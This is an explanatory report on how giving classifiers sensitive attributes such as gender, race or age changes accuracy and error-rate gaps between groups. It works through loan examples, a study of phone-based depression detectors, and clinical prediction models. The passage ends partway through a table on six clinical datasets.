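# How adding sensitive attributes to training and testing changes group accuracy gaps in classifiers, and why the direction varies

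## Sensitive attributes, group gaps and four ways to build a classifier

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes using recorded information about them. Banks use classifiers to predict which applicants will repay a loan, hospitals use them to flag patients who may have a disease, and courts use them to estimate which defendants will offend again. Researchers call a personal characteristic a sensitive attribute when unequal treatment based on it is a concern, as with gender, race, age and immigration status. They call it a protected attribute where the law covers it. United States law, for example, protects race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth.

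Anyone who builds a classifier has to decide whether to give it the sensitive attribute. The idea that a model is fair if it does not use the attribute is called fairness through unawareness. Computer scientists have criticised this idea for more than a decade, partly because a model without the attribute can perform much worse for one group than for another. Studies that add the attribute report different results. The accuracy gap between groups shrinks in some, grows in others, and sometimes moves to a different attribute.

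### From records to predictions

Suppose a bank has records of past borrowers. Each record contains inputs, or features, such as income and credit history, and an outcome, which is whether the borrower repaid. A training procedure uses these records, the training data, to search a family of possible rules for the one that best reproduces the outcomes. The family might be all weighted sums of the inputs, or all decision trees up to a certain size. Most procedures first produce a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance of a positive outcome, then apply a threshold to turn the score into a yes or a no.

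A rule can fit its training data well by memorising their quirks, so developers hold back some records as test data and check the finished rule on them. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of people the rule classifies correctly. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fair machine learning, shows how accuracy can mislead with the example of a classifier that predicts that nobody will die in traffic. It is right nearly every time because fatal accidents are rare, but it is useless for assessing risk.

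The same chapter gives the most accurate rule possible, which predicts "positive" for any combination of inputs where the true chance of a positive outcome exceeds one half, and "negative" otherwise. (The one-half threshold assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A lender who loses far more on a default than it earns on a good loan would set it higher.) In practice, training only approximates the true chances, but the ideal rule is useful as a thought experiment because it separates the effect of information from the effects of scarce data and crude models.

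### Four designs

A developer can handle a sensitive attribute in four ways. The last column of the table shows each as a logistic regression, a common model that adds up weighted inputs and uses a function L to convert the total into a score between 0 and 1. The other inputs are x, their weights are w, and the person's group is s, coded 0 or 1.

| Design | Attribute in training | Attribute at prediction | Score |
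|---|---|---|---|
| Never used | no | no | L(w·x) |
| Train-only use | yes | no | L(w·x), with the group influencing the choice of w |
| Attribute as an input | yes | yes | L(w·x + v·s) |
| One model per group | yes | yes | L(w₀·x) or L(w₁·x) |

The first two designs produce an unaware model, which does not receive the attribute when it makes predictions. The other two produce an aware model.

People usually associate fairness through unawareness with the first design, but common definitions also include the second. Under the definition in *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (2026), an algorithm is fair as long as decision making does not explicitly use protected attributes, so a model can qualify even if its developer used them heavily beforehand. For example, the developer might add a penalty for differences between groups to the quantity that training minimises, or alter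 the training records so that they carry less information about the group. According to Amir Haeri and Zweig's *The Crucial Role of Sensitive Attributes in Fair Classification* (2020), most methods for making classifiers fairer use the attribute indirectly in ways like these. Setting a different threshold for each group after training, however, requires knowing the person's group at the moment of decision, so the system uses the attribute even if the underlying score is computed without it.

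With the attribute as an input, the logistic regression in the table gains one weight, v, which shifts every score in one group by the same amount before L is applied. Both groups still share all the other weights. Fitting one model per group lets every weight differ between groups. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017) developed this design in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, and researchers call the resulting models decoupled classifiers. In a small example from Amir Haeri and Zweig, one straight-line boundary on two inputs classifies 97% of the majority group and 71% of the minority correctly, while a separate line for each group classifies everyone correctly. For a flexible enough family of rules, adding the attribute as an input is equivalent to fitting one model per group. For example, a decision tree of unlimited size over yes/no inputs can split on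 the group first and then grow a separate tree on each side.

### Measuring the gaps

For example, a bank might have 1,000 loan applicants, 800 in group A and 200 in group B. Its only input for each applicant is a feature X, which equals 1 for half of each group and 0 for the other half. In group A, 90% of applicants with X = 1 and 10% of those with X = 0 would repay. In group B, the figures are 40% and 10%.

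If the bank leaves the group out, it has to treat everyone with X = 1 alike. Of those 500 people, 360 from A and 40 from B would repay, which makes 80%, so the ideal unaware rule predicts repayment. Of the 500 with X = 0 only 50 would repay, and the rule predicts default. A confusion table sets such predictions against outcomes. Here is the one for group A:

| Group A | Would repay | Would default |
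|---|---|---|
| Predicted to repay | 360 | 40 |
| Predicted to default | 40 | 360 |

And for group B:

| Group B | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to repay | 40 | 60 |
| Predicted to default | 10 | 90 |

The rule correctly classifies 720 of the 800 people in A (90%) and 130 of the 200 in B (65%). The accuracy gap is the difference, 25 percentage points.

The two error-rate gaps measure false negatives and false positives separately. The false negative rate is the share of people with a positive outcome whom the rule labels negative. It is 10% in A (40 of 400) and 20% in B (10 of 50), a gap of 10 points. The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative outcome whom the rule labels positive. It is 10% in A (40 of 400) and 40% in B (60 of 150), a gap of 30 points.

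The selection gap is the difference between the groups' shares of people classified as positive. Both shares are 50%, so the gap is zero. Whether a positive label benefits a person depends on the task. A lender's positive label leads to a loan, but a court's may mean "likely to reoffend", in which case a false positive is the error that harms the person.

In the terminology of *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025), a classifier satisfies accuracy parity if it has no accuracy gap, demographic parity if it has no selection gap, and equalized odds if it has no gap in either error rate. The rule above satisfies only demographic parity.

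A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the outcome is true, here 50% in A and 25% in B. Different base rates make some gaps very hard to avoid. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) explains that when the distribution of risk differs between groups, even a model that captures each person's risk accurately will generally have different error rates for each group. An error-rate gap by itself is therefore weak evidence of a defect in the model.

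Calibration concerns the scores behind the decisions. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people who receive a score of 30% have the outcome. The unaware score for X = 1 is 80%, and 80% of the 500 applicants who receive it would repay. But 90% of those in A would repay and only 40% of those in B, so the score is too low for A and far too high for B. *Classification* explains that the ideal score is calibrated within any group that the inputs identify, and X alone does not identify who belongs to B.

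Calibration does not rule out unfair treatment either. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If majority and minority applicants default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated in both groups. But the bank can still use them to turn away creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas.

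To compare two models, Chouldechova and G'Sell (2017), in *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?*, subtract one model's group gap from the other's. They use signed gaps because a gap can reverse direction while staying the same size. They also show that models with similar overall accuracy can have very different group gaps. In data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, the commercial risk tool COMPAS predicted reoffending with 66% accuracy and a simple count of prior offences with 64%, yet the two disagreed on 32% of cases. Among young men, the gap in false positive rates between Black and White defendants was large for COMPAS and close to zero for the count.

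### Proxies

Other inputs can still carry information about a sensitive attribute after its column is removed from the data. Such an input is called a proxy, and one example is a postcode that indicates race. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes "redundant encodings" of group membership, and points out that months of online activity may reveal a person's sexual orientation even after the field that states it is deleted.

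Inputs can jointly reveal a sensitive attribute even if each is only weakly related to it. *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a slight statistical association with being female in the United States. One such signal barely helps to guess a person's gender, but the many signals in a browsing history can together support an accurate guess. If a model relied on the attribute, removing it and retraining on data rich in such signals can produce nearly the same model. A developer may also remove every input that correlates highly with the group, which *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) calls suppression. However, those inputs may carry legitimate information about the outcome.

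A proxy does not act exactly like the attribute it stands for. Suppose the bank above also records whether an applicant lives in a certain postcode, and that 90% of group B and 5% of group A do, whatever their X and whether or not they would repay. The applicants with X = 1 in that postcode are 90 people from B, of whom 36 would repay, and 20 from A, of whom 18 would. Just under half of them would repay (54 of 110), so the ideal rule turns them all down. Accuracy in B rises from 65% to 74%. In A it falls from 90% to 88%, because the rule now refuses 18 good borrowers to avoid 54 bad ones from B and two from A. The accuracy gap drops from 25 points to 14, partly because accuracy in A fell.

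### Fairness through awareness, then and now

"Fairness through awareness" sounds like the plain opposite of unawareness, and many writers now use it that way. It began with a narrower meaning. The paper by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, which came out as a preprint in 2011 and in published form in 2012, starts from the principle that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. It assumes a distance d(x, y) between any two people, specific to the task at hand and running from 0 for people who are alike to 1 for people who have nothing relevant in common. The classifier may use chance, so each person x has a probability distribution over outcomes, M(x). The fairness condition is

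D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures how far apart the two distributions are. If two loan applicants are at distance 0.1 and the first gets a loan with probability 0.7, the second must get one with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. Within that limit the lender is free to pursue its own interests.

In "Fairness Through Awareness", awareness means that the distance measure may take group membership into account. Dwork and colleagues illustrate the need for this with two cultures. In the first, the most talented students go into science and engineering and the less talented go into finance, while in the second the reverse is true. An employer who ignores culture and recruits from finance may hire the same share of each group but still pick the less talented students from the first. A measure that accounts for culture would place an engineer from the first culture close to a financier from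 the second.

Someone has to supply the measure of how similar two people are. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012) suggests that a regulator could impose it or a civil rights organisation could propose it, with the public free to inspect and dispute it. The paper describes the availability of such a measure as one of the most challenging parts of its scheme. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) still lists this as a drawback of the approach, by then usually called individual fairness.

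Some papers still use "fairness through awareness" in its original sense. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) tests for it by pairing defendants from the protected and unprotected groups who have similar records, then checking whether a model classifies the two members of a pair differently. All four models in that study failed. Other papers use "awareness" without the distance measure. In *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024), the "awareness framework" is the setting in which a classifier can use the sensitive attribute at prediction, and *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) similarly distinguishes "attribute-aware" and "attribute-blind" settings. "Fairness through awareness" can also mean, more loosely, any deliberate use of the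 attribute to make a model fairer.

A model that is aware in the modern sense can still violate the 2012 fairness condition of Dwork and colleagues. A bank that lends to everyone above a sharp cut-off accepts one applicant and refuses another whose prospects are almost the same. This breaks the condition under any sensible measure of creditworthiness, whether or not the bank uses the applicant's group.

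### Adding the attribute to an ideal model

If the bank uses each applicant's group as well as X, but not the postcode, nothing changes in A. In B, applicants with X = 1 have a 40% chance of repaying, which is below one half, so the ideal aware rule predicts default for them too.

| | A, unaware | A, aware | B, unaware | B, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 65% | 75% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% | 20% | 100% |
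| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 40% | 0% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The accuracy gap falls from 25 points to 15, and the scores are now calibrated in both groups. Most of the other gaps widen. Nobody in B gets a loan any more, including the 50 people who would have repaid one, and the selection gap grows from zero to 50 points. The false negative gap grows from 10 points to 90. For these 1,000 people, awareness makes the classifier look fairer if judged only by accuracy and less fair if judged only by loans.

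No group lost accuracy, and with an ideal model none can. Let p(x, a) be the true chance of a positive outcome among people in group a with inputs x. Predicting "positive" for them is right with probability p(x, a), and predicting "negative" is right with probability 1 − p(x, a). The aware rule picks the more likely outcome for each group separately. An unaware rule must make the same prediction for everyone with the same x, so it may pick the less likely outcome for some groups. Averaged over x, the aware rule is therefore at least as accurate in every group.

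*To Split or Not to Split* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a wider class of performance measures, even when the comparison is with the unaware classifier that maximizes the worst-off group's performance. The result requires the group itself as an input. The postcode lowered A's accuracy because members of both groups still had to share one prediction.

Where the aware and unaware predictions differ for a group, using the attribute raises the group's accuracy at that x by |2p(x, a) − 1|, which is 0.2 for a chance of 40%. In the loan example this applies to half of group B, which accounts for its 10-point gain. The unaware prediction depends on the average of the groups' chances, weighted by their numbers at that x. With two groups, this average lies between the two chances, so it cannot be on the opposite side of one half from both, and only one group can gain at any given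 x. The smaller group tends to gain because it has less weight in the average, but a large group can also gain if its own chance is close to one half.

If G_A and G_B are the total gains in the two groups, then

new accuracy gap = old accuracy gap + G_A − G_B

with the gap taken as A's accuracy minus B's. Neither gain can be negative, but their difference can have either sign, and the old gap may have either sign too.

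A second example has the same 800 people in A and 200 in B, with X again split evenly in both groups. In A, the chance of repaying is 60% at X = 1 and 40% at X = 0. In B, it is 30% at X = 1 and zero at X = 0. Without the group as an input, the rule predicts repayment at X = 1, where 270 of the 500 applicants (54%) would repay, and default at X = 0, where 32% would. These predictions are correct for 480 of the 800 people in A (60%) and 130 of the 200 in B (65%). With the group as an input, the rule predicts default for B at X = 1 as well, since only 30% of those applicants would repay. Accuracy in B rises to 85%, while accuracy in A stays at 60%.

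The accuracy gap has grown from 5 points to 25, although neither group lost accuracy. In both examples, accuracy rose for the smaller group, B, and did not change for the larger one. The gap narrowed in the first example because B started behind, and widened in the second because B started ahead. Group B also lost all its loans in both examples, so the guarantee that neither group loses accuracy does not extend to selection or to each individual in the group.

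Using the sensitive attribute can also lead a lender to make loans it would otherwise refuse. In an example from *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019), the ordinary input relates to repayment differently in each group, so a lender that doesn't know the group estimates that every applicant has a one-half chance of being a good borrower. If it needs a higher chance than that, it lends to nobody. When it can use the group, it lends to half the members of each group and makes money.

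According to Wang and colleagues, an ideal model gains most from awareness when the same inputs imply different chances of a given label in the two groups and the inputs have similar distributions in both, as X does in the two examples above. If the groups rarely share the same inputs, the inputs already indicate group membership, and an unaware model can adapt to each group without the attribute.

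The guarantee holds for a model that can represent any rule, when the true probabilities are known and the outcomes are recorded correctly. But giving a classifier the sensitive attribute can make its predictions less accurate for a group if the model comes from a limited family, the data are finite, or there is label bias. Label bias means that errors in the recorded outcome differ between groups, as they may when arrests are used to measure crime.

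## Detecting depression from students' phones: gaps that shrink, grow and move

Phones and fitness trackers can record how long their owners sleep, how far they travel and how often they unlock the screen. Researchers in behavioural sensing train classifiers on these records to detect depression without questionnaires. In *Illuminating the Unseen*, Zhang, Das Swain and colleagues (2024) took eight published depression detectors that used no sensitive attributes and added five such attributes to each, one at a time. Statistically significant gaps between groups appeared more often than they disappeared, especially between groups defined by the attribute just added.

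An ideal model cannot lose accuracy in any group when it is given another attribute. These detectors are far from ideal, because they learn from a few hundred students and most extract very little from the phone data.

### The students and the detectors

The data come from GLOBEM, a public collection built from a study of undergraduates at the University of Washington. Smartphones and Fitbits recorded the students' sleep, movement, calls and phone use around the clock during a ten-week spring term each year from 2018 to 2021. The four yearly datasets hold about 700 records from about 500 students, since some took part in more than one year. At the end of each term, every student filled in the Beck Depression Inventory-II, a standard questionnaire. The detectors predict whether a student scored 13 or more, which counts as at least mild depressive symptoms.

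Zhang and colleagues divided the students into two groups on each of five attributes: gender, race, immigration status, sexual orientation, and whether they were first-generation college students. The groups are coarse. "Non-white", for example, combines Black, Asian, Latino and biracial students, and "non-male" includes women, transgender and genderqueer students. The researchers dropped disability status because the sample had too few disabled students.

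They label each detector with its lead author's name. The Wang in this table is not the Wang of *To Split or Not to Split*. The third column gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a detector's accuracy on depressed students and its accuracy on other students. Random guessing scores 50%, as does giving everyone the same label. The last two columns tally how each detector's gaps changed when it received the attributes, out of 75 entries per detector.

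| Detector | Method | Balanced accuracy over the four years | Entries with more gaps | Entries with fewer gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wahle | support vector machine and random forest | 51–54% | 19 | 4 |
| Saeb | logistic regression | 50–59% | 25 | 20 |
| Farhan | support vector machine | 55–61% | 19 | 11 |
| Canzian | support vector machine | 50–54% | 15 | 12 |
| Wang | logistic regression | 50–58% | 16 | 9 |
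| Lu | multi-task learning | 55–61% | 24 | 10 |
| Xu "interpretable" | AdaBoost, a weighted vote of many simple rules | 67–83% | 12 | 4 |
| Xu "personalized" | collaborative filtering, which compares students with similar behaviour | 69–79% | 0 | 5 |

The researchers left out a ninth detector because it scored about 11 points lower in their tests than in earlier tests on the same data.

For each detector and year, they measured the accuracy gap and both error-rate gaps, counting a missed case of depression as a false negative. They ignored the selection gap because depression is more common in some groups than in others, so equal shares of positive predictions would contradict the evidence. But this difference in base rates also tends to make error rates differ between groups, as Corbett-Davies and Goel explained for risk scores.

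Before the researchers added sensitive attributes, all eight detectors had significant gaps on some attributes. The more accurate detectors tended to have fewer. All of them had fewer gaps in 2020, when the pandemic began, and the researchers suggest that the pandemic's effect on students overshadowed differences between groups.

### Counting the changes

The researchers describe their intervention as a way to reduce bias. It turns an unaware model into an aware one by supplying the attribute in both training and testing. Combining eight detectors, five added attributes and four years produced 160 new classifiers.

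Zhang and colleagues report the results in three tables, one for each kind of gap. Each row is a detector with one added attribute, and each column is an attribute the researchers checked for a gap. An entry of 3 means a significant gap appeared in three of the four years, and −1 means a gap vanished in one year. Each cell holds a single number, so a gap that appeared in 2018 and another that vanished in 2021 would presumably cancel to zero.

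The tables have 600 entries in total. This tally counts how many of them are positive, negative or zero, and then repeats the count for the 120 entries that concern the added attribute itself. (One blank cell counts as zero.)

| Kind of gap | All: more | All: fewer | All: no change | Added attribute: more | Added attribute: fewer | Added attribute: no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33 | 29 | 138 | 11 | 4 | 25 |
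| False negative | 38 | 14 | 148 | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| False positive | 59 | 32 | 109 | 22 | 5 | 13 |
| Total | 130 | 75 | 395 | 53 | 10 | 57 |

About two thirds of the entries did not change. Among those that did, accuracy gaps appeared and vanished about equally often, while gaps in the error rates appeared about twice as often as they vanished. Increases outnumbered decreases by more than five to one on the added attribute, but only by 77 to 65 on the other four attributes.

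Differences in base rates may explain the pattern on the added attribute. In *Towards Human-Centered Behavioral Sensing for Student Support*, a doctoral dissertation that draws on the same study, Zhang (2025) shows that depression scores differed significantly by first-generation status, gender, immigration status and race in 2019, and by first-generation status and sexual orientation in 2021. If the phone data are weak predictors of depression, group membership becomes one of the more useful inputs. The detector then flags more people in the group where depression is more common. It misses fewer of that group's depressed students but wrongly flags more of those who are not depressed, so both error rates move away from those of the other group. The same thing happened in the earlier loan example, when the ideal aware rule stopped lending to group B.

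### Three detectors

The entries below follow one added attribute through three of the detectors.

| Detector and added attribute | Kind of gap | First-generation | Gender | Immigration | Race | Sexual orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeb, first-generation status | Accuracy | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| | False negative | +3 | +2 | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| | False positive | +4 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
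| Canzian, immigration status | Accuracy | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | False negative | 0 | 0 | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| | False positive | −1 | −1 | +3 | +1 | −1 |
| Xu "interpretable", first-generation status | Accuracy | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | False negative | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | False positive | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

**Saeb.** When first-generation status was added to this detector, an accuracy gap disappeared on each of the five attributes, but false negative gaps appeared on first-generation status, gender and race. The detector also had a false positive gap on first-generation status in all four years, though it had none before.

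An extreme example shows how one change can do both. Suppose 60 of 100 first-generation students are depressed, and 40 of 100 other students are. If the phone data are useless, the detector might label everyone "not depressed". It then correctly labels 40% of the first-generation students and 60% of the others, an accuracy gap of 20 points. It misses every depressed student and wrongly flags nobody in either group, so there is no gap in either error rate.

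Once the detector is given first-generation status, its most accurate rule is to label every first-generation student depressed and nobody else. Accuracy is then 60% in both groups, so the accuracy gap is gone. First-generation students have a false negative rate of zero and a false positive rate of 100%, and the other students have the reverse. Balanced accuracy has risen from 50% to 60%, but the detector now uses only first-generation status.

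The Saeb detector is a logistic regression. If its other inputs barely separate the students, the one weight added for a sensitive attribute can move most of a group across the threshold. Some of the unaware detectors may have given nearly everyone the same label. In 2019 the Wang detector's balanced accuracy was exactly 50.0%. The Wang and Saeb detectors' results on both error rates were tied across all five attributes that year, as they would be if every group had the same rate.

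**Canzian.** Adding immigration status left this detector's count of accuracy gaps on immigration unchanged, but opened a false negative gap and a false positive gap on immigration, each in three of the four years. This is possible because a group's overall error is a weighted average of its two error rates:

share classified wrongly = b × (false negative rate) + (1 − b) × (false positive rate)

where b is the group's base rate. If one rate falls while the other rises, the sum can stay where it was. Take 50 immigrant students, 25 of them depressed. A detector that misses 10 depressed students and wrongly flags 10 others is right about 60% of the group. If it later misses only 2 and wrongly flags 18, it is still right about 60%, but the false negative rate has dropped from 40% to 8% and the false positive rate has climbed from 40% to 72%. If nothing changes for the other students, whose rates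 were also 40%, both error rates now have a gap of 32 points and accuracy has none.

The change matters to the students because a missed case means no offer of help and a false alarm may mean an unwelcome intervention. The published counts do not show which group had the higher rate, so readers cannot tell from them whether depressed immigrant students became easier or harder to find.

Zhang and colleagues use the Xu "interpretable" detector as their main example because it was relatively accurate and had few gaps to begin with. Adding first-generation status removed its one gap on that attribute, a false negative gap in 2020, but opened gender gaps in accuracy and the false positive rate in 2021. The researchers conclude that reducing bias on one attribute introduced bias on another. They also mention harm on sexual orientation, but their tables show no change there. Gaps moved between attributes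 similarly when Amsterdam reweighted the training data for a welfare-fraud model, described later in this report.

The rest of the detector's results weaken that conclusion. Adding immigration status, race or sexual orientation instead also removed the false negative gap on first-generation status and opened both gaps on gender. Only adding gender had a different effect. The improvement for first-generation students therefore cannot depend on the model having data on which students are first-generation. A likelier explanation is that any extra column slightly changes which simple rules the training procedure selects, and that a few altered predictions are enough to move a gap across the threshold for statistical significance. Similarly, in the Xu "personalized" detector, the number of false positive gaps on race fell by one whichever attribute the researchers added. The paper does not report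 a test with a column of random numbers, which would have shown how much of the change comes from the attribute itself.

### What it takes for a gap to vanish

To test for a gap, the researchers scored each prediction 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, then compared the two groups' scores with a Mann-Whitney U test. The test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ. In their example of 20 invented people, the detector is wrong about 4 of the 6 in the protected group and 3 of the other 14, an accuracy gap of 45 points. Yet an exact test on those figures gives a p-value of about 0.12, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

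Testing five attributes at once gives chance more opportunities to produce a gap, so the researchers applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It ranks the five p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold that depends on its rank i:

threshold = (i / 5) × 0.05

The smallest p-value has to be below 0.01, the next below 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. The paper's detailed results tables list these thresholds as adjusted p-values, so every figure in the table for the original detectors is a multiple of 0.01. The figures show the order of the five p-values, not the size of any gap. For the accuracy gap on gender in 2021, for example, the Xu "interpretable" detector has 0.010 both before and after the researchers added first-generation status, and only an asterisk shows which result is significant.

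The correction also makes each attribute's result depend on the p-values of the others. Suppose the p-value for gender is 0.015 and the p-value for race is 0.008. Race ranks first and passes its threshold of 0.01, and gender ranks second and passes its threshold of 0.02. If the gap on race then closes and its p-value rises to 0.3, gender moves up to first place and misses the threshold of 0.01. The count of significant gaps falls by two, although the errors on gender have not changed. The reverse can also happen, so some of the movement between attributes may come from the test.

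The researchers' correction is also slightly stricter than the standard one, which finds the largest p-value that passes its threshold and accepts every smaller one as well. The researchers compared each p-value only with its own threshold, which can leave out a gap that the standard procedure would count.

Small groups make these results less stable. The data contain roughly 700 records over four years, so each yearly dataset has about 175 students. Zhang gives group sizes for a closely related sample, the 188 students whose grades the dissertation predicts from the spring 2018 data. Of these, 57 were first-generation students and 21 belonged to sexual minorities. If half of those 21 were depressed, changing the prediction for one depressed student would move the group's false negative rate by about 10 percentage points.

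The first-generation comparison is more reliable but still imprecise. If half of the 57 first-generation students and half of the 131 others are depressed, and the detector misses about half of the depressed students in each group, the standard error of the false negative gap is about 11 points. A gap must then reach about 22 points to be significant at the 0.05 level and about 29 points to pass the strictest threshold. A gap that narrowed from 30 points to 20 could therefore disappear from the tables, and one that grew from 20 to 30 could appear as new.

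The correction also covers only five tests at a time. With 160 new classifiers and three kinds of gap, there are 480 sets of five tests. Even if the groups did not differ, up to about 24 of these sets could contain a false alarm. Testing combinations of attributes would add more checks, a limit that also affects clinical prediction models.

Changes were far more common among the weakest detectors. Six of the eight did not exceed 61% balanced accuracy in any year, and 41% of their entries changed when the researchers added an attribute, compared with 14% for the two Xu detectors. When a detector is close to guessing, its errors have little to do with the students' behaviour, and a new input can easily rearrange them. The tables are therefore good evidence that adding an attribute can disturb a weak model in any direction, but we can learn little from them about the effect of a particular attribute.

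The dissertation describes the 2024 paper as a preprint and reprints its table for the original detectors, with the thresholds still labelled as adjusted p-values. It leaves out the tables on added attributes and the discussion of trade-offs between them. It adds interviews with researchers in the field, several of whom said small samples could keep models from generalising. One also said that people's routines change, so a classifier that worked for someone three months ago may no longer work. Such changes would add to the differences between years.

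### School pupils and room temperature

Zhang and colleagues repeated the exercise on a different kind of model, a regression. It predicted scores from 1 to 5 for emotional, cognitive and behavioural engagement, so there were no false positives or negatives to count. The data came from 23 pupils aged 15 to 17 at a private school, who wore wristbands for four weeks and answered surveys about their engagement in class. The wristbands measured movement, pulse, skin temperature and the skin's electrical activity.

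The researchers looked for groups whose scores the model predicted too high or too low, using a statistical method that allows for repeated answers from the same pupil. They found no significant difference by gender, but they did find differences in emotional engagement by language class, by how comfortable pupils were with the room temperature, and by the course they had just attended. For the language class in Room 41, actual scores exceeded predictions by 0.72 points more than in the comparison room (p = 0.003).

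They then gave the model each pupil's language class in both training and testing. This is the same intervention as adding a sensitive attribute, although language class is not one in the usual sense.

| Gap in emotional engagement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Room 41 compared with Room 40 | 0.72 (p = 0.003) | 0.24 (p = 0.325) |
| Pupils happy with the temperature compared with pupils who wanted it cooler | 0.29 (p = 0.011) | 0.29 (p = 0.009) |
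| After English compared with after chapel | 0.49 (p = 0.043) | 0.58 (p = 0.016) |

The gap between language classes was no longer significant, but the gaps by temperature and course remained. By the paper's estimates, the language gap shrank by about two thirds, while the temperature gap did not change. The remaining language gap is estimated at 0.24 with a standard error of 0.24, so it could plausibly be anything from zero to about 0.7, nearly as large as before.

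Room 41 also had only two pupils, who gave 53 responses between them, so the class label narrows each response down to one of two people. The model may have learned how engaged those two pupils usually reported feeling, which would not help it predict engagement for new pupils in the class.

The temperature result also needs care because its p-value does not test the measure of fairness the researchers chose. They used mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, which was 0.63 for pupils who were happy with the temperature and 0.82 for those who wanted the room cooler. The reported p-value of 0.011 comes from a test of whether predictions lean too high or too low. A model can be equally far off for two groups while overestimating one and underestimating the other.

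## Sex and age in clinical prediction models: groups made worse off by a shared rule

Zhang and colleagues judged each change to a depression detector by the gaps between groups. As the loan examples showed, a gap can narrow partly because one group gets worse predictions, and it can widen even though no group's predictions get worse, so patients can't tell from the gap whether they benefit from disclosing personal information. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2023) examined that question in *When Personalization Harms Performance* for clinical prediction models, which estimate, for example, whether a patient has a disease or will die in intensive care.

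Many of these models use sensitive attributes by design. SAPS II, a severity score for intensive care, includes AIDS, and the Denver HIV Risk Score includes sexual practices. In most of the datasets that Suriyakumar and colleagues examined, at least one group got less accurate predictions from a model that used sensitive attributes than from one that didn't, although developers tend to assume that such information can only improve predictions.

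### The fair use conditions

Suriyakumar and colleagues call a model's use of a group attribute "fair use" if it meets two conditions. Let R_g be the error rate in group g. For every group g and every other group g′:

R_g(aware model, told g) ≤ R_g(unaware model)

R_g(aware model, told g) ≤ R_g(aware model, told g′)

The condition on the unaware model, called rationality, means that no group would get more accurate predictions by not reporting its membership. Envy-freeness means that no group would get more accurate predictions by claiming to be a different one. If both conditions hold, people who want accurate predictions have no reason to misreport or withhold their group. Neither condition requires the groups to have equal accuracy.

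To check rationality, the developer trains an unaware model in the same way as the aware one, then compares their errors in each group on people held out from training. Checking envy-freeness requires no further training. The developer reruns the aware model with each person's group field changed to each of the other groups and compares the errors. With six groups, that makes 6 comparisons for rationality and 30 for envy-freeness.

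The conditions concern group averages, so an aware model can satisfy both and still misclassify a patient whom the unaware model would have classified correctly.

### Screening for sleep apnoea

In one of the paper's examples, a logistic regression screens 1,152 people for obstructive sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The aware version uses sex and age group as inputs. The table gives error rates on the training data.

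| Group | People | Unaware | Aware | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% | −11.3 |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% | +2.8 |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% | −1.2 |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% | −0.2 |
| Women 60 and over | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% | +2.6 |
| Men 60 and over | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% | −2.8 |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% | −1.0 |

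Among the 123 women aged 60 and over, the unaware model is wrong about roughly 24 and the aware model about roughly 27. Using sex and age adds about three errors, so the aware model violates rationality for this group. A developer who looked only at the bottom row would miss this, because that row shows an improvement.

Adding the attributes also narrowed the gap between the sexes at some ages and widened it at others. Under 30, women's error rate was 14.2 points higher than men's without the attributes and 0.1 points higher with them. Part of this narrowing came from men's predictions getting worse. At 60 and over, the gap grew from 8.3 points to 13.7.

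### Six clinical datasets

Suriyakumar and colleagues repeated the comparison on six clinical datasets, holding out 20% of each for testing. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding sex and age to a logistic regression. In the shared model, each sex and each age group has its own weight, and all patients share the remaining weights. The separate models are decoupled classifiers, one logistic regression for each combination of sex and age group.

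| Dataset | People | Attributes | Shared model: everyone | Shared model: best / worst group | Separate models: everyone | Separate models: best / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| apnea | 1,152 | age, sex | −1.0 | 0.0 / −9.6 | +7.0 | +21.7 / −7.8 |
| cardio_eicu | 1,341 | age, sex | −0.4 | 0.0 / −3.1 | −0.9 | +13.0 / −8.6 |
| cardio_mimic | 5,289 | age, sex | +0.3 | +0.9 / −0.1 | +2.2 | +7.9 / 0.0 |
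| heart | 181 | age, sex | −1.3 | 0.0 / −6.8 | +2.6 | +10.6 / −8.4 |
| mortality | 25,366 | age, sex | −0.2 | +0.8 / −2.5 | +3.2 | +20.8 / −0.6 |
| saps | 7,797 | age, HIV status | 0.0 | +16.4 / −12.2 | +0.4 | +3.5 / −23.3 |

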